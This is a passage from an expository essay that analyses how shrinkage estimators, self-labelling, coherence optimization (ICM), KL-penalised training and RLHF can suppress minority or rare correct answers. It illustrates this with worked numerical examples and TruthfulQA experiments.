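Here $x$ is the observed score, $\mu$ is an average score, and $r$ is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between people. Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, present the formula as one way to estimate true scores when calculating how consistently a test would pass or fail the same person. They set $\mu$ to the average for everyone who took the test. A tester who thinks two groups differ could use each group's average instead.

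Suppose a test's reliability is 0.8, group A averages 60, group B averages 75, and one member of each group scores 80. Shrinking each score toward its group's average gives an estimate of $0.2 \times 60 + 0.8 \times 80 = 76$ for the member of A and 79 for the member of B. If the pass mark is 78, only the member of B passes, although both scored 80. The 3-point gap is the same for any score they share, and it grows as the test becomes less reliable. At a reliability of 0.5, the estimates are 70 and 77.5.

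The argument for using group averages is that they make the estimates more accurate. If the averages and the reliability are correct, members of A who score 80 have true scores that average 76, because more of them owe their score to luck. Pulling everyone towards a common average of 67.5 (for groups of equal size) gives both people 77.5. Among people who score 80, that is on average 1.5 points too high for those in A and 1.5 points too low for those in B. The raw score of 80 is too high for both groups, by 4 points for A and 1 point for B.

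One argument against shrinkage is that people with the same true score can get different estimates on average, depending on their group. Suppose a member of group A and a member of group B both have true scores of 80. Over many tests, their estimates average 76 for the member of A and 79 for the member of B. The member of A would need a true score of almost 84 to average 79. Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, argues that such estimates are inconsistent with some traditional assumptions of classical test theory. In that theory, a person's errors average zero over repeated tests, but here the errors for the member of A average minus 4.

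A longer, more reliable test would reduce both problems, but with any fixed test the tester has to choose between them. Using raw scores treats people of equal ability equally but mispredicts how the groups will perform. Shrinking scores toward group averages gives good predictions for the groups but disadvantages able members of the lower-scoring one. This is the same conflict between ensemble risk and individual risk, except that the people who lose now belong to the same group.

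### Neighbourhoods with few poor children

Small hospitals were worse than average, and shrinkage hid this. In estimates of social mobility in the United States, by contrast, the places with the least data tend to do better. The Opportunity Atlas, a public dataset, estimates for each Census tract (a small district) how children from low-income families fare as adults. A project in Seattle used shrunken estimates from the Atlas to select high-mobility tracts.

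Ordinary empirical Bayes assumes prior independence, meaning that the precision of a measurement is unrelated to the true value. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) shows that this assumption fails in the Atlas. One Atlas measure is the probability that a Black child whose parents were at the 25th percentile of income reaches the top fifth. Tracts with many low-income Black families have large samples and therefore precise estimates, but they also tend to be poorer and to have lower mobility. Tracts with few such families have noisy estimates and, on average, higher mobility. Standard shrinkage pulls these noisy estimates most strongly towards an average that is too low for them.

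The choice of centre can reverse a ranking. As an invented example, suppose mobility averages 10% over all tracts, 16% among tracts with noisy estimates and 9% among tracts with precise ones. A noisy tract has a raw estimate of 20%, and shrinkage keeps a third of its distance from the centre. A precise tract has a raw estimate of 14% and keeps nine tenths. Shrinking both towards the overall average gives 13.3% for the noisy tract and 13.6% for the precise one. Shrinking each towards the average for tracts of similar precision gives 17.3% and 13.5%, so the noisy tract ranks higher.

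Chen's remedy, called CLOSE, lets the prior change with the standard error $\sigma_i$ of each estimate:

$$\theta_i = m(\sigma_i) + s(\sigma_i)\,u_i$$

The mean $m$ and spread $s$ of the true value $\theta_i$ depend on $\sigma_i$, while $u_i$ has the same distribution for every tract, with mean 0 and variance 1. The method estimates $m$ and $s$ as smooth functions of $\sigma_i$, estimates the distribution of $u_i$ from the rescaled data, and then applies Bayes' rule to each tract. Prior independence is the special case in which $m$ and $s$ are constant.

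Chen compared the methods on 15 measures of mobility. In simulations built to resemble the Atlas, CLOSE achieved over 90% of the largest possible reduction in squared error relative to the raw estimates. Conventional shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% for some measures. In a separate test on held-out data, which imitated the selection in Seattle, the tracts selected with CLOSE had higher mobility than those selected with conventional shrinkage. The median advantage of CLOSE over conventional shrinkage was 3.2 times the advantage of conventional shrinkage over the raw estimates. For a few measures, the tracts selected with conventional shrinkage were worse than those selected with the raw estimates.

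The Seattle project probably avoided the most serious effects of this because it used a measure that pools children of all races. Chen found only a mild violation of prior independence for that measure, and conventional shrinkage still beat the raw estimates. CLOSE also assumes that the shape of the distribution is the same at every level of precision, though Chen proves a limit on how badly the method can do when that is false. But under CLOSE, a tract with few poor children and low mobility would get an estimate that is too high, just as a good small hospital gets one that is too pessimistic.

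### Classifiers that learn from their own labels

A similar harm can arise without a formula that pulls answers towards an average. In semi-supervised learning, a classifier labels most of its own training data, so its existing predictions take the place of the missing true labels. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues on photographs of cars and dogs therefore belong with these cases. They used methods from 2019 and 2020, so their numbers are a poor guide to current systems, but their analysis of who gains and who loses applies more generally.

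Their benefit ratio compares the gain from guessed labels with the gain that true labels would have brought:

$$\text{BR} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The three accuracies are measured after training with guessed labels, before that training, and after training with true labels for every example. A ratio of 1 means the guessed labels were as useful as the true labels. Zhu and colleagues compare theoretical upper limits on the errors to derive the approximation $\text{BR} \approx 1 - \eta/\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels that the classifier's guesses put into a subgroup's training data and $\Delta$ is the benefit of having more examples.

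For a subgroup with 100 true labels among 10,000 examples, $\Delta$ is about 0.27 (for limits that hold with 95% probability). If the classifier starts with a 10% error rate on this subgroup, the approximate ratio is 0.63. If it starts at 40%, the ratio is about -0.49. The same procedure could therefore help one subgroup and harm another with just as much data, though these figures come from worst-case limits and are not forecasts.

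Zhu and colleagues also tested the idea on online comments that mention a racial or ethnic group, which the classifier had to label as toxic or not. They looked at eight subgroups: toxic and non-toxic comments about Asian, Black, Latino and white people.

| Training data | Subgroups with lower accuracy after self-labelling | Standard deviation of benefit ratios (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
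| 400 true labels, unbalanced | Toxic/white, non-toxic/Black, non-toxic/Latino | 19.3 |
| 400, true labels balanced | Non-toxic/Black, non-toxic/Latino | 17.3 |
| 400, all data balanced | Non-toxic/white | 15.3 |
| 800, all data balanced | None | 7.6 |

Balancing the data helped somewhat, and doubling the number of true labels helped more. But the subgroups that did worse changed from one row of the table to the next, and comments about white people were among them twice. The balanced 400-label runs had only around 50 true labels per subgroup, so some of this variation is likely to be chance. The table is better evidence that self-labelling has uneven effects than that it harms any particular group.

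Subgroups can lose accuracy even when the classifier isn't trained to distinguish them. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers to sort photographs into 20 broad categories, then measured accuracy on the 100 narrower categories inside them. Some narrow categories had negative benefit ratios, which a broad category's accuracy can conceal.

### When being rare goes with being different

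For the methods that shrink towards a centre, one expression covers the harm to a group. If shrinkage gives weight $w$ to each member's own data and the rest to a centre $\mu$, and the group's true average is $m$, then

$$\text{average error} = (1-w)(\mu - m)$$

The first factor is large when data on each member are scarce, and the second when the group differs from the centre. If either is zero, the estimates for the group are unbiased on average. In the simplified hospital model, a group whose true death rate is 8 points above the centre gets estimates that are about 7.8 points too low if each hospital has 10 patients, but only 1.1 points too low if each has 2,000. If the hospitals with 10 patients are no different from the rest on average, their estimates are right on average too. Shrinkage therefore harms a group when its members have little data and also differ from the rest on average.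 Who bears the harm depends on how the estimates are used. Underestimated death rates make a hospital look safer than it is, which benefits the hospital and endangers its patients.

Rarity also matters because a small group contributes little to the common average, which therefore lies further from that group's own average. Suppose that group A makes up only a tenth of the examinees in the test example, where everyone has equally good data. The common average is then 73.5, close to B's 75 and far from A's 60. Shrinking towards it shifts the estimates for A by 2.7 points on average and those for B by only 0.3.

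The classifiers have no explicit centre, but similarly, they can do well on a subgroup with few true labels only if what they learned from other examples applies to it.

This suggests that it isn't necessarily a mistake for a language model to discount a belief that is rare in the corpus. The risk is in subjects where unpopular answers are right more often than the pretrained prior implies. Medicare's statisticians could correct for hospital size because every hospital's volume was on record, but a question seldom comes with a label showing that its popular answer is unreliable.

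## What the theory of coherence optimization implies for minority views

Without such a label, a self-training method has only the pretrained prior to rely on. Qiu and colleagues argue that this can be enough, and they give the fullest theory of why. They define coherence optimization as the search for the most coherent set of answers to a whole collection of questions. Their main concern is overall accuracy, but their definitions also imply that what happens to an unusual answer depends on how consistent its holders are, as well as how many there are.

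### Coherence in bits

To calculate coherence, put the questions in any order. The model gives a probability to the first answer, then to the next answer given the first, and so on:

$$\chi(\pi) = \log_2 p(a_1) + \log_2 p(a_2 \mid a_1) + \log_2 p(a_3 \mid a_1, a_2) + \dots$$

Here $\pi$ is a set of answers, with one answer $a_i$ to each question. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the joint probability of the set, so $\chi(\pi) = \log_2 P(\pi)$. A set with a joint probability of 1/8 has a coherence of -3.

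The coherence of a set of answers also determines how many bits it takes to write the set down. An efficient code uses short code words for likely messages, and the ideal length for a message with probability $P$ is $-\log_2 P$ bits. A set with a coherence of -3 therefore takes 3 bits, and the most coherent set has the shortest description. If the model assigns a true answer a probability of one in a thousand, even after seeing the other answers, that answer adds about 10 bits, while an answer that follows from the others adds almost none.

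Qiu and colleagues think that a small number of "personas", or recurring combinations of opinion and style, account for much of what people write online, and that models tend to adopt whichever persona is most common in the current context. With four equally likely personas and 16 questions, it takes 32 bits to specify a persona for each question separately, but only 2 bits to specify one for all of them. Coherence therefore penalises a model for changing its views to suit the context, which Qiu and colleagues see as a merit. They hope the model will combine the different personas' knowledge. But keeping one persona and dropping the rest also takes few bits, and a small experiment of theirs had this outcome. A minority position that a model voices only in certain contexts could easily disappear in this way.

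The definition assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter. This is true of exact Bayesian reasoning but only roughly true of language models, and Qiu and colleagues say nobody has yet bounded the error.

### What the accuracy guarantee requires

Their guarantee covers a learner that has some labels. The learner knows the correct answers to $N$ questions drawn at random, and chooses the set of answers $\pi$ with the highest value of

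$$\text{accuracy on the labelled questions} - \sqrt{\frac{-2\chi(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The square root is a penalty for incoherence. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every set's true accuracy is within this penalty of its accuracy on the labelled questions. The completely correct set $\pi^*$ gets all the labelled questions right, so the learner will only choose a different set if that set's penalised score is at least as good. Their Proposition 5.4 concludes that the chosen set has an accuracy of at least

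$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = -2\chi(\pi^*) + \log_2 e$$

For $N = 1000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, if the truth has a coherence of -20 bits, then $G$ is 41.4 and the guaranteed accuracy is about 70%. At -200 bits, the guarantee drops to about 10%, and below -247 bits there is none. Eighteen true answers with a probability of one in a thousand each are enough to lower the truth's coherence from -20 to -200 bits. Restoring the 70% guarantee would then take about 9,000 labels.

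These figures are pessimistic. Applying the penalty theorem directly halves both shortfalls, giving 85% and 55%. Even these higher figures can greatly understate performance. If the 200 bits are spread evenly over 1,000 questions, each true answer has a probability of 87% given the earlier ones, and choosing the likeliest answer at each step would get every question right.

If most of the 200 bits come from the eighteen unlikely answers, a learner could get all eighteen wrong and still be 98.2% accurate.

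By Theorem 5.5, the prior in the penalty that maximises a lower bound on accuracy is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the distribution that generates the true answers. KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode answers from one distribution using a code designed for another. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available approximation to the distribution of true answers.

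That last step is doubtful for rare correct beliefs. Pretraining brings a model close to what people write, which is the wrong target when most writers are mistaken. For example, the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence is in August. A prior that gives this date a probability of 30% needs 1.74 bits to encode it, while a prior trained on historians' work that gives it 90% needs only 0.15, so the historians' prior is better under the theorem.

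Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's claim of optimality means little unless the lower bound is tight, because someone can subtract something from any valid bound and call a method optimal for the result. The theorem also requires a very small $\delta$, so it describes exceptionally unlucky outcomes. They have not compared coherence with other penalties using the same amount of compute. Their runs on school maths problems raised accuracy but did not include this comparison. Their test of different priors fits the theorem, but it scored eight models by their ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two responses, so the ratings measure popularity as well as truth.

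"Worst-case" here refers to bad luck in the draw, not to the questions or people that fare worst. Theorem 5.5 does not limit the errors on any one kind of question, whereas the restricted Bayes rules of Hodges and Lehmann cap the risk for every individual.

Methods such as ICM maximise coherence without any labelled questions. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that this gives much the same result as the penalised rule, with the pretraining text serving as the labels, and they support this with a heuristic argument. The conjecture holds only when the number of unlabelled questions is about the same as the effective number of relevant pretraining examples. In a niche subject the unlabelled questions can easily outnumber those examples, and they warn that the damage to accuracy can then be arbitrarily large. Running many rounds of this training on many questions is therefore a bad idea for topics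 on which little has been written.

### Accuracy when people disagree

Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that the chosen answer to a random question matches the target answer. They allow the target itself to be random, so the same formula can represent either uncertainty about a single truth or disagreement within a population.

Suppose 60% of people answer A to some question and 40% answer B. A model that always answers A matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time matches only 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). By this measure, always giving the most common answer is more accurate than reproducing the population's shares, even though it ignores the minority. That is reasonable if A and B are rival dates for the same event, but on a contested moral question it means counting the views of 40% of people as errors.

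The accuracy guaranteed by Theorem 5.5 also falls as people's answers become more varied, once a sign error in the published formula is corrected. The formula adds a term for the target's entropy, a measure of this variety, but the proof subtracts it.

### How a consistent minority can win

Qiu and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that coherence optimization always favours the majority. In an imaginary population, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use it. Half of them put mustard on burgers and half use something else. Independently of that, half dip their fries in ketchup and half use something else. This gives four combinations, each used by 17.5% of the population.

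Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food, at 30% compared with 35% for each alternative. But choosing mayonnaise for both is the most likely combination, with a coherence of -1.74 compared with -2.51 for any other, so coherence optimization selects it. This choice is wrong by the definition of accuracy above, because answering "mayonnaise" twice matches a random person 30% of the time, while answering "mustard" and "ketchup" matches 35% of the time.

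In practice, the search samples sets of answers with probability proportional to $P(\pi)^\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ this distribution is the pretrained prior, and larger values of $\beta$ shift probability toward the most coherent sets. At $\beta = 2$ the mayonnaise pair's share is $0.09/(0.09 + 4 \times 0.0306)$, or 42%. The table compares this with a case where the 70% all choose mustard and ketchup, and a case where the majority is divided as before but the model sharpens its answer distribution for each question separately.

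| Power ($\beta$) | Mayonnaise pair, divided majority | Mayonnaise pair, united majority | Mayonnaise, each question sharpened separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 42% | 16% | 27% |
| 4 | 68% | 3% | 21% |

The same minority can therefore gain or lose, depending on how its opponents' views are distributed and whether the method evaluates the questions together.

The majority doesn't have to be as divided as this. Suppose 30% of people always answer B. The other 70% answer each question independently, choosing A with probability 80%. A leads 56% to 44% on any one question. The probability of answering A to all of $k$ questions is $0.7 \times 0.8^k$, and the probability of answering B to all of them is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2^k$.

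| Number of questions | All A | All B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.448 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.358 | 0.306 |
| 4 | 0.287 | 0.301 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.300 |

With four or more questions, the most coherent set becomes all B. This change comes only from the number of questions, since nobody has changed their mind and A still leads on every question.

ICM's score is even more favorable to small blocs. Because it scores each label given *all* the others, it leaves out the penalty for the early answers, which is where a bloc's small size lowers its score. If only 5% of people always answer B, and the other 95% behave as before, it takes 14 questions for all B to become the more coherent set, but only four under ICM's measure of mutual predictability. An actual ICM run may never find the bloc's labels, because it changes only one or two labels at a time. The difference between the two scores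 also matters less as the number of questions grows, which is why Qiu and colleagues expect them to mostly agree on large datasets.

Coherence optimization helps people who hold a package of views, such as members of a strict religious movement or a political faction, or believers in an elaborate conspiracy theory. It does not help someone who is conventional in everything except one correct belief. If the answers to different questions are independent, their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities, so the most coherent set consists of the most popular answer to each question. An isolated minority answer with a 30% share is then left out.

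A rare correct belief can do better if other facts support it, and it tends to survive when the popular error has no consistent set of related answers. Suppose we also ask the model when Congress ordered the parchment copy of the Declaration that the delegates signed. The true answer, 19 July, fits only with the August signing. Say the model gives 28% to the two true dates together and 2% to the August signing with a wrong date for the order. The remaining 70% goes to a signing on 4 July, split equally among four wrong dates for the order. Coherence optimization then selects the true pair, which has 28% against 17.5% for each pair with the July signing. But if the whole 70% goes to a single wrong date for the order, it selects the July signing, by 70% to 28%.

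### Averaging and choosing the peak

Coherence optimization closely resembles empirical Bayes. In both, a prior estimated from many cases affects the answer for each one, which can make the answers for unusual cases worse. But the shrinkage formulas in empirical Bayes take an average under the prior, while coherence optimization chooses the prior's peak. The difference is easy to miss in the standard examples because a bell curve's average and peak are the same.

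The average and the peak (the most likely value) differ when there are two camps. Suppose a quantity is -2 for 70% of people and 2 for the other 30%, and we haven't measured the person in front of us. The average is -0.8 and the peak is -2.

| | Squared error for the 70% | Squared error for the 30% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (-0.8) | 1.44 | 7.84 | 3.36 |
| Peak (-2) | 0 | 16 | 4.80 |

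The peak matches the majority's view exactly and is as far as possible from the minority's, while the average matches nobody's view but moves towards the minority's. Verbal answers usually have no midpoint, so the closest equivalent to averaging is to give one answer 70% of the time and the other 30%, as ordinary sampling from a pretrained model does. Training for coherence moves the model away from answering in these proportions.

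Additional data also works differently in the two methods. More turns at bat would have reduced the pull on Clemente's estimate, because each one is a new measurement of Clemente. An unlabelled question adds no measurement of anything outside the model and only changes which combinations of answers are likely, as when the fourth question made B win. The most applicable lesson from empirical Bayes is that a good average can hide large individual errors. Picking a peak is closer to sharpening than to shrinkage. It also leaves no obvious place for a cap like limited translation, because there is no gradual pull to limit, though a developer can choose a lower $\beta$.

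### What a penalty for leaving the prior does

A common safeguard in training is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The training then maximises the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

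Here $\pi_0$ is the old model and $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. If every answer earns the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and the solution is $\pi_0$. The penalty by itself therefore leaves an 80/20 split unchanged.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains an identity for the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. The negative of this divergence equals the entropy of the new model's answers plus the average log probability that the old model gives them. Entropy is higher when probability is spread over many answers, and the second term is higher when the new model concentrates on answers that were already likely. Their sum is highest when every answer, including minority ones, keeps the probability it had under the old model.

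Huang and colleagues analyse what happens when the reward is the model's own log probability, $R(y) = \log \pi_0(y)$. This reward strengthens the term that favours likely answers without strengthening the entropy term that offsets it. The solution is then proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{1+1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, which weights reward and penalty equally, every probability is squared and rescaled, so an 80/20 split becomes 94/6. The split becomes 89/11 with $\lambda = 2$ and 98.5/1.5 with $\lambda = 0.5$. The minority answer's share never reaches zero, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ it is about one in four million.

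The penalty is therefore not to blame for the loss. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning in general. It attributes the concentration on a few outcomes to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes. To prevent this, it proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards.

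Huang and colleagues aim for concentration, and define a sharpened model as one that puts nearly all its probability on the single most likely response to nearly every prompt. A fully sharpened model drops a less likely answer with a 49% share as completely as one with 1%. Sharpening also selects a specific string of words rather than an opinion, so it can favor a minority view. If a majority view is split among ten phrasings with 7% each, while a minority view is always expressed in the same slogan, with 30%, sharpening whole responses selects the slogan.

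Sharpening improves accuracy only if likelier responses tend to be more accurate. Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 responses to each question and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. They compared its accuracy with that of greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest next word at every step. Across seven models and six sets of questions, accuracy rose in 24 of the 42 combinations and fell in the other 18. Greedy decoding is a rough form of sharpening, so this comparison understates the total benefit. Still, the results suggest that a response's likelihood is an unreliable sign of its accuracy.

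### Preference collapse

A related problem arises when the rewards come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then trains on its rewards with a KL penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the result is biased even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With $\lambda = 1$, the trained model's share for each of two responses is proportional to

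$$\text{share in the starting model} \times \text{share of people who prefer it}$$

Suppose the starting model favours A by 80 to 20, while people favour B by 60 to 40. Multiplying the model's and people's shares gives 0.32 for A and 0.12 for B, so the trained model still favours A, by 73 to 27. The starting model's preference can therefore outweigh that of a human majority. If the starting model favours A by 99 to 1, the result is 98.5 to 1.5. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme version preference collapse, in which the model practically ignores a minority preference.

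If the starting model already matches people's preferences, the formula counts those preferences twice. This squares the probabilities and, after rescaling, turns a 70/30 split into 84/16. Huang and colleagues' self-reward has the same effect, because rewarding a model with its own log probability amounts to counting its prior again as if it were a separate set of opinions.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The best solution then exactly reproduces the shares in the reward model. In its pure form, however, the method made OPT-1.3B produce largely meaningless text, because the bonus also rewards variety among nonsensical responses. They therefore apply the bonus only to responses whose probability in the starting model meets a threshold, and keep the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. On pairs of generated responses, this reduced the mismatch with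 the reward model by 41% for OPT-1.3B and 29% for Llama-2-7B. These were small models even in 2024, and the mismatch may partly reflect differences in response length. The method also gives no protection to very rare views that fall below the threshold, because it treats them the same way as nonsense.

The entropy bonus doesn't help when the reward is the pretrained model's own log probability, because training then reproduces the pretrained prior exactly and achieves nothing. With this reward, any gain in accuracy comes from the same sharpening that reduces minority shares. A developer could sharpen a model on maths and leave political questions alone, but this wouldn't protect rare correct beliefs, because nobody knows in advance which factual questions to exclude.

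### Coherence between different wordings

Coherence need not favour the most likely answer. In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) instead call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent prompts, such as a question and its paraphrase. Their method, which they call a projection, finds the coherent model closest to the original.

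Suppose a model answers B 20% of the time to one wording of a question and 40% of the time to another, and users ask both equally often. If closeness is measured by squared distance, the projected model answers B 30% of the time to both wordings. If it is measured by KL divergence, the projected model answers B 29% of the time, which is a rescaled geometric mean. In both cases the method averages the model's answers to the two wordings, so B remains a minority answer with about the same overall share as before.

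Mohri and colleagues prove that the projected model is at least as close to an ideal model as the original was, provided the ideal model is itself coherent. This guarantee again holds only on average. If the ideal share for B is 40%, the original model was exactly right on one wording, and the projection makes the model less accurate on that wording while cutting the average KL divergence roughly in half.

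The geometric mean can also sharply reduce the share of an answer that is rare under one wording. If B has a 40% share under one wording but only 0.1% under the other, the KL version gives it 2.5%, while squared distance gives it about 20%. If B's share is exactly zero under one wording, the KL version sets it to zero under both. A view that the model expresses only when users phrase the question in a certain way could nearly vanish. But this happens because the model's answers to the two wordings differ so sharply, and it can happen to a popular answer as well as an unpopular one.

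The proofs by Mohri and colleagues show that making a model more consistent need not make it more conventional. A method that averages over paraphrases mostly preserves minority shares, which a method that selects the single likeliest answer cannot do. However, they offer no experiments, and their projection differs from what ICM and majority reward do.

### The case against slavery

The obvious objection to coherence optimization is that a conspiracy theory can be perfectly coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained prior contains much factual knowledge, so most coherent falsehoods conflict with some of it and score badly. They add that stronger reasoning should expose contradictions that are not obvious from the text alone. They also argue from history that people came to see slavery as immoral because it was inconsistent with the principle of innate human rights. Abolition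 was once a minority position, so on this view optimizing for coherence can help minority moral views as well as threaten them.

Coherence rewards short descriptions, and a principle that applies to everyone is shorter to state than one with a list of exceptions. But people can resolve a contradiction in more than one way. Defenders of slavery who also believed in equal rights could give up equal rights rather than slavery.

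Suppose a model trained on the writings of a slave-owning society assigns 50% probability to accepting both equal rights and slavery, 25% to rejecting equal rights and accepting slavery, 20% to accepting equal rights and condemning slavery, and 5% to rejecting both. The most coherent set is the hypocritical first one, because coherence is measured by joint probability and many writers held both views. If reasoning or a consistency check like ICM's rules out that combination, the most probable remaining set is the one that rejects equal rights and accepts slavery, at 25%. The abolitionist set can only overtake it if further questions are added. For example, if one more question about rights divides the 25% evenly into two sets of 12.5%, while the abolitionists all agree on it, the abolitionist set becomes the most probable at 20%.

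Qiu and colleagues say that new observations, such as the philosophical idea of universal rights, showed that the old view was incoherent, but self-training adds no new observations from outside the model. A model that reasons at length may come up with new arguments, but its prior still determines which side of a contradiction it gives up.

They also expect coherence to favour the truth if the truth has a shorter description than a random set of answers drawn from the prior has on average. Otherwise, they say, the search may settle on a coherent falsehood. In the sauce example the average is 2.28 bits, so the mayonnaise pair, at 1.74 bits, would meet this condition if it were the truth, but mustard and ketchup, at 2.51 bits, would not.

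Coherence optimization can still select a falsehood when the condition is met. Suppose a prior gives 50% to a coherent falsehood, 30% to the truth, and 1% to each of twenty other sets. The average description is 2.35 bits and the truth takes 1.74, so the condition holds. But the falsehood takes 1 bit, so coherence optimization selects it.

Even a few labels would change this. With 1,000 labelled questions and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalties for the truth and the falsehood differ by less than 0.006, so the truth would score better as long as the falsehood were wrong on at least six of the questions.

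## Tests with known answers: can coherence recover an unpopular truth?

To check how often coherence selects a popular falsehood, experimenters can hide the correct answers, have a method label the questions, and then grade the labels. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans collected 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. A method that adopts the popular answer should do badly on this benchmark.

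### ICM on common misconceptions

Wen and colleagues turned TruthfulQA into a true-or-false task. Each item gives a question and one proposed answer, and the model judges whether the answer is correct. ICM labelled 2,560 of these items. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on ICM's labels and tested it on 1,000 other items. For comparison, they separately trained the model on the true labels and on the majority of ten answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o for each item. They repeated the experiment with solutions to school maths problems (using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B) and with pairs of chatbot responses, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless one.

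| Task | ICM labels | Human or true labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Better chatbot response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

Before this training, the 70B model got about 60% of the TruthfulQA items right. At least 31% of the items therefore went from wrong to right. Sharpening each label separately would have left accuracy at about 60%, because it never changes which of two labels is more likely. If ICM had adopted the misconceptions wholesale, accuracy would have fallen.

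The result also doesn't depend on lucky starting labels. In a separate test with the 8B model, Wen and colleagues made all of ICM's starting labels wrong instead of random. Accuracy dropped only moderately, since the search can correct earlier labels. ICM did not end up with every label reversed, as it might have from such a start.

ICM can also find answers that people often get wrong. Five human annotators, given one blog post by a man and one by a woman, identified the man's post only 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, the same accuracy as with true labels.

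### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and the researchers labeled that one as better. They prompted the model only to pick the better poem. ICM with Llama 70B did no better than chance.

The model can presumably tell which poems mention the sun. But nothing in the task indicates that it should use this distinction, and its general idea of a good poem has little to do with the sun. Wen and colleagues say the concept is not "salient" to the model. Salience here means how readily a model applies a distinction when the task allows several.

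The poem test shows a fairly mild limit. No method could guess an arbitrary preference without being told, and a sentence about the sun in the prompt would probably have been enough. ICM also chose the sun poems about half the time, so it wasn't biased against them. Real minority values usually have supporters who have written about them, so the model may know them well. But the test suggests that this knowledge isn't enough, and that someone whose idea of "better" differs from the usual one has to say so or supply labels.

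### Problems with the TruthfulQA result

The 90.9% looks less impressive given that the true labels had leaked into ICM's consistency rule, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. For each question, the rule required two answers to receive the same predicted label if their true labels matched, and different predicted labels if they didn't. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. The rule forces London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to be all true or all false, so a model that knows London is a capital can correctly label Saint Petersburg false without knowing anything about it.

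This can help a lot. Suppose a question has six proposed answers, and the model judges each one correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. If it only has to choose between the correct labelling and its exact reverse, it can pick the one that agrees with most of its six judgements and guess when they tie. It then gets all six labels right 84% of the time.

But the leak probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that bootstrapping without the rule moved accuracy closer to that of true labels with each round.

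The wording of the answers is another problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, including their length, hedging and number of negations. Without using the questions, it distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. According to the project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because "no" is often the right reply to a question about a myth.

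Unlike this classifier, ICM had no true labels to learn the cues from. But if true answers tend to sound cautious and false ones sweeping, labels that follow tone will predict each other well. In a comment on Wen and colleagues' announcement of ICM, someone replicating the work reported asking the model to explain its labels. The model described one group as factual, nuanced or dependent on context, and the other as myths and exaggerations. The second group included the claim that the Declaration of Independence was signed on 4 July, so the labelling seems to have favoured the less popular date here. The replicator still objected, in *How does an LLM explain it's unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?*, that "nuanced" against "exaggerated" is a shortcut that doesn't fit the dataset's purpose.

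Training on true labels can teach the same shortcut. Namjoo and colleagues built a test of 131 questions in which the false answer sounds cautious and the true answer is a bare assertion. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B, trained on TruthfulQA, got only 26.7% of them right. Training it on a cleaned version, without the pairs that gave most away, raised this to 45.0%. Matching the accuracy of true labels on TruthfulQA therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to recognise truth. (The audit covers a newer version of the benchmark with two answers per question, so the cues may be stronger or weaker in the version that Wen and colleagues used.)

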